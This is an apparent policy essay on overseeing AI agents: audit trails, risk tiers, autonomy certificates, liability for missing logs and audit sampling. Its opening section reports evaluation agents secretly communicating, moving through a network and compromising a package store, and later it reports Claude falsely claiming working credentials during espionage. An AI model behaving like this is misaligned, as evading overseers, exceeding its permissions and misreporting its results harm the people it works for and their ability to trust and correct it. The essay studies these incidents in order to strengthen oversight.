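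| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package store to communicate and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI replaced the store and fixed the known flaw |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed, and agents began a new message board the next day |

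Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the first two. By 27 June, people at OpenAI had read the records correctly. But the report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. A better audit trail would have done little to help them understand it. The published account gives no names, so an outsider can trace the decision to continue only to "on-call response staff".

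California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The warnings seem to support the state's case, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. But the agents used previously unknown flaws in the package store, and OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR's report can't settle the dispute because it didn't examine the safeguards.

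### When the provider sees only the model

The evidence was divided differently in a case Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on roughly thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it investigated the extent of the activity, closed accounts and warned the affected organisations.

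Anthropic could see the accounts, the instructions and the agent's work, but it didn't run the targets' networks, so it depended on the victims to confirm what the attackers had accessed. By Anthropic's account, Claude sometimes exaggerated its successes, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. Investigators would therefore need the victim's records to check whether a theft reported in a transcript had happened.

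Identifying the people responsible was also harder in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's agents were its own, so once it had matched the credentials, it knew which company had run them. An Anthropic account can be traced to whoever opened it, perhaps under a false name. Anthropic was highly confident that a state was responsible, but outsiders had little published evidence to check this against.

### Would a tier have helped?

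If an assessor had applied the TrustX framework to OpenAI's evaluation in June, the agents' days of work without approval would have suggested autonomy level L5 and therefore Tier 3, the highest. But an assessor who looked mainly at possible harm could have defended a low grade, since the agents supposedly couldn't affect anything outside a sealed test. Feng and colleagues make an exception for such closed environments. The grade's reliability would have depended on the evidence that the environment was closed, and after 26 May that evidence was poor.

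Tier 3 calls for continuous monitoring. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI designed the system knowing what to look for, and the alert of 27 June didn't stop anything. Under a newer rule, which seems more useful, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

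A risk tier that lapsed after a major change might have helped most. It would have lapsed on 5 July, with the discovery that somebody had taken over the package store, and someone would have had to show that the test was sealed before restarting it. An assessor would also have had to grade the agents together, because OpenAI had set them up as separate runs and a form for one agent would have recorded no contact with the others.

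The incident does support grading deployments instead of models. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products.

A risk tier would have been nearly useless against the spies. A company using Claude Code might have put it in Tier 3, because it can run commands on other systems, and added human approval. But here the spies were the deployers, and they had no reason to grade themselves honestly or accept any control that got in their way. Only controls that Anthropic operated, such as watching for misuse and closing accounts, could constrain them.

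## Who checks the records, and what makes firms keep them?

OpenAI chose which transcripts METR's investigators saw first. A bank can likewise choose which records most people who might check its refund agent see first, and it also decides much of what the agent records. No US federal law requires AI companies to undergo outside audits. Six companies have promised to hire auditors for their own models by 31 December 2026, but the promise is voluntary and doesn't cover a bank's use of those models.

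The bank also has a reason to keep poor records. A good log helps it find faults, but a customer's lawyer can use the same log in court.

### Five ways to check the refund agent

| Who checks | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that runs it | None | Everything the bank holds | Knows the agent best | Low | Can switch it off, but may not want to |
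| Internal audit | Separate department, same employer | Everything the bank holds | Knows the bank, perhaps not AI | Salaries | Can ask the board to act |
| Outside auditor | Separate firm, though the bank usually pays | Whatever the contract allows | Can specialise | Fees | Can refuse to sign off |
| Certifier | Separate body, though the applicant usually pays | A test copy and documents | Knows one standard well | A fee for each renewal | Can withhold the certificate |
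| Government examiner | High | Can demand records | Hard to recruit and keep | Taxes or levies | Can order changes |

A bank's internal auditors would probably be the first to notice that forty employees approve refunds through one login, because they can look at the approval system whenever they like. But the bank pays their salaries, so they have more to fear from its managers than an outside firm does. The outside firm may learn about the shared login only if it thinks to ask.

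A government examiner can be independent of a firm and still get its records. Under the Bank Service Company Act, American banking regulators can also examine services that outside companies perform for a bank, which helps when the vendor holds much of the evidence. But examiners lack time, and because the OCC's framework for agents imposes no new duties, much also depends on what an individual examiner decides to ask.

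Most of these checkers can't stop a payment. If an outside auditor finds that the $200 block doesn't work, the agent will keep paying until somebody at the bank switches it off. The bank could agree beforehand that certain findings, such as a payment above $200 with no matching approval, will suspend the agent automatically.

### How an audit produces a grade

Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the audit firm Eticas, describe how to turn an instruction like "check whether the agent leaks personal data" into a test. An auditor picks one way the leak could happen, tries to provoke it, and measures how often it occurs. Fixed cut-offs convert that rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and the worst severity determines a grade from A to E. A separate flag shows whether the problem appeared in one test or several.

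They use the worst result because an average can hide the problem. In their example, GPT-4 never leaked when asked plainly but often did under pressure, so its average leak rate of 45% over all three tests described neither case.

The cut-offs also depend on how the model got the address. The top severity starts at a 60% leak rate if someone typed the address into the conversation, but at 30% if the model memorised it during training, because the user then had no warning that the model might reveal it.

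Eticas publishes its list of risks and this worked example, but keeps most of its other cut-offs private. Although this is reasonable for a company that sells audits, it makes the grades a poor basis for a legal duty, because a regulator that receives a B can't tell whether another auditor would have given a D. A regulator that relies on such grades should at least see the cut-offs in confidence.

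### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer applies for the certificate, so the refund agent's vendor would apply, not the bank. The certifier could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company.

The vendor would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. This resembles a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the vendor would get a digital certificate, stored with the agent's other details, where other developers and agents could read it. If the agent failed, the vendor could revise the agent or the case and try again.

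To certify the refund agent at L4, a certifier might send it claims for $190, $210 and $900 and check whether it waits for approval of the last two. It could also leave a request for approval unanswered, or plant a message saying the manager has already agreed. Because the tests are private, the vendor can't simply train the agent to pass them.

The certificate applies to one operating environment and one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools. A change to either can invalidate it. The vendor would then have to apply again, although a minor update could get a quicker review. Feng and colleagues don't propose a fixed expiry date.

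Under this arrangement, changes made after the sale can invalidate the certificate, but anyone who reads it will still see L4. The bank might raise the approval limit or connect a new database without telling the vendor, and the AI company might update the model without telling either of them. A certifier could reduce the problem by recording the exact model version and settings, and having the agent's software compare them with its current ones each time it starts.

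An L4 certificate would help a bank predict when the agent will stop and ask, which is one input to the risk tier, but it wouldn't show whether the agent pays the right people. No certifier appears to issue such certificates yet.

### Certification schemes that already operate

AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched it in 2025, also arranges insurance for agents that meet it. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification involves both a review of the applicant's controls and technical tests of the agent.

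Galdon Clavell and colleagues list one of the standard's controls, on preventing leaks of personal data, as an exact match for the risk in their example. This is outside evidence of what the standard requires. No one appears to have published a comparison of incidents involving certified and uncertified agents, so it is unclear how much safer a certified refund agent would be.

Combining certification with insurance is promising because an insurer loses money if it certifies bad agents. But the benefit depends on whether the people who award the certificate share those losses. If they earn mainly from fees, they have the same reason to be lenient as any other certifier.

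Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, applies to an organisation's system for managing AI. A bank could meet it with a sound process for assessing its agents, but one of those agents could still fail to check for earlier refunds.

### The White House Accord's deadlines

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines for the six companies. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

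| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| | Hire an external auditor |
| | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Neither date had arrived when Stan's report appeared on 6 December. A company can meet the commitment to hire an auditor just by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

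About two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to go further. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which Congress has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

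| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | July bill in committee; one sponsor has revised it | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |
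| Backers | Revised version: a Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

The July version of FRONTIER, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has three size classes, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to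 retain a licensed verifier as well. Roughly five companies are that large. The revised bill may use different figures.

The verifier would judge whether a company's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, according to King, a supporter at the Foundation for American Innovation. The bill defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. A refund agent that wrongly refuses 1,000 customers falls far below that threshold, so even if Congress passed the bill, it would not send anyone to check the bank's log.

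Voluntary schemes may come closer. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that states are building markets in which companies can choose to have outsiders check their products for everyday risks, including unreliable business agents.

### When a good log helps the other side

OpenAI's records show that its staff noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The records help explain the incident but also seem to support California's lawsuit. A company that had logged less might be in a better legal position.

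The same could happen to the bank. Suppose 100 customers sue over $900 refunds that the agent refused, and the bank was at fault in 60 cases. Those 60 customers would win if there were a complete log, but perhaps 15 of them would have enough evidence of their own to win without one.

| The bank's records | Customers who win | The bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 60 | $54,000 |
| No log; customers must prove their case | 15 | $13,500 |
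| No log; the court presumes the bank was at fault | 100 | $90,000 |

Keeping the log costs the bank $40,500 if customers must prove their case, but saves it $36,000 if the court presumes fault when records are missing.

American federal courts already penalise some missing records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost. The court may presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to keep it from the other side. The rule leaves a large gap because it covers only lost records, so it doesn't apply to a bank that never recorded approvals.

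Wage law goes further, because American employers must record the hours their staff work. Since the Supreme Court decided *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* in 1946, workers whose employer kept inadequate records have been able to rely on a reasonable estimate of their hours, which the employer must then rebut. This works because the law specifies which records employers must keep, and a presumption for agents would need a similar list.

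The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, lets a court presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so it wouldn't help a customer whose only loss was a $140 refund.

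A presumption should be narrow. If the approval field is missing, it is fair to presume that no employee approved the payment. Presuming that every customer's claim was valid would be much less fair, because any server failure would then encourage false claims. The bank should also be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as its payment records.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Without a duty to keep records, some developers who expect more lawsuits may choose to log less.

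Companies also need to be able to investigate a failure without having their findings used against them in court. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident can't serve as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although the underlying facts generally can. A similar rule for agents could protect the bank's own analysis of what went wrong while still giving the customer access to the log.

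### Insurers, buyers and incident reports

An insurer that covers the refund agent's mistakes has good reason to ask for a log. It can charge the bank more if there is no log, or refuse to cover payments that the bank can't document. But insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, and agents have little claims history. Some insurers may prefer not to cover agents. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance can also make a bank less careful, unless the bank has to pay part of each loss.

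Buyers can act sooner. A large bank can refuse to buy an agent unless the vendor provides records of the agent's tool calls. A small credit union has less bargaining power, but it benefits if the vendor builds this feature for a larger customer. The US government has used its purchasing power this way in cloud computing. Under its FedRAMP programme, companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies need a security authorisation, which normally involves an outside assessment. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the requirement.

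Incident reporting gives regulators information that no single company has. California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues, argues that how the state implements the law will matter far beyond California. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add a federal reporting duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

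A reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If one bank reviews its refunds closely and reports 40 errors, while another reviews nothing and reports none, a careless supervisor might investigate the first. Penalties should therefore be heavier for hiding an incident than for having one. Similarly, American aviation has since the 1970s usually let pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a system that NASA runs.

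### Do audits favour large companies?

An audit costs a small company more in proportion to its business. An audit that costs $100,000 a year would add $5 to each claim at a bank that handles 20,000 claims a year, but only five cents at one that handles two million.

Financial regulation has faced the same complaint. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required outside audits of listed companies' financial controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from that audit, but their managers must still assess the controls. FRONTIER's size classes reflect similar reasoning.

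Company size is a weaker guide to how much harm an agent can do. A payments start-up with ten employees might let its agent move far more than $200. It would be better to reduce the audit for small companies whose agents can do little damage and keep the logging duty for everyone, since records cost very little to store and protect. Small banks that use the same vendor could also share one assessment of the vendor's software, and each pay only for a check of its own settings.

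### Can an auditor be strict with a paying client?

Good evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. The researchers assigned auditors to randomly chosen plants, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

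Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Judging an agent's refunds is also harder than reading a pollution meter. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports.

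Some American proposals address only part of this. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would prevent a bonus for a good report, but a company could still switch evaluators the next year. The draft would also require evaluators who find an imminent risk of the kinds it lists to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which would make those findings harder to hide.

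The July version of FRONTIER has conflict-of-interest rules and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom, which supports the bill, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods, but they might also compete by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence would deter this only if the government repeated some of the verifiers' checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that the bill does enough to set up the office that would carry it out.

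### Too many records to read

With eight events per claim, a refund agent that handles 20,000 claims a year produces 160,000 log entries. Nobody will read them all, but auditors rarely need to. If a share *p* of claims is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* claims contains at least one error is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent wrongly pays 0.2% of claims, or 40 a year, a sample of 500 claims has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong payment, and a sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance. At five minutes per claim, checking 1,500 would take one person about three weeks. The auditor has to choose the sample, and the bank should seal the log before the auditor does so. Otherwise, the bank could alter the chosen records.

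Sampling is unlikely to catch a single disastrous payment. If only one claim in the year is fraudulent, a sample of 1,500 has a 7.5% chance of including it. To catch such a payment, software should compare every payment with its approval and the bank's payment records, since that comparison takes no judgement.

Tax collection suggests that such matching can work on a large scale. The US tax authority estimated that people misreported about 1% of their wages, which employers report separately, but 55% of income with little or no separate reporting. Employers also deduct tax from wages in advance, so matching doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the authority's computers can compare far more returns than its staff could examine.

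Claims that need judgement are harder to check automatically. Suppose a language model reads all 20,000 claims, catches 80% of the 40 bad payments and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Employees would then have 431 claims to read, including 32 real errors. That is manageable, but METR found that its own AI reviewer made careless mistakes and was sometimes too lenient with the agents. A reviewer built on the same model as the refund agent might also make the same mistakes as that agent.

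The other eight errors would be among the 19,569 unflagged claims. If the bank checked 500 of those at random, it would probably find none of the eight and might conclude that the reviewer misses nothing. The bank would learn more by adding 100 known bad claims to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.
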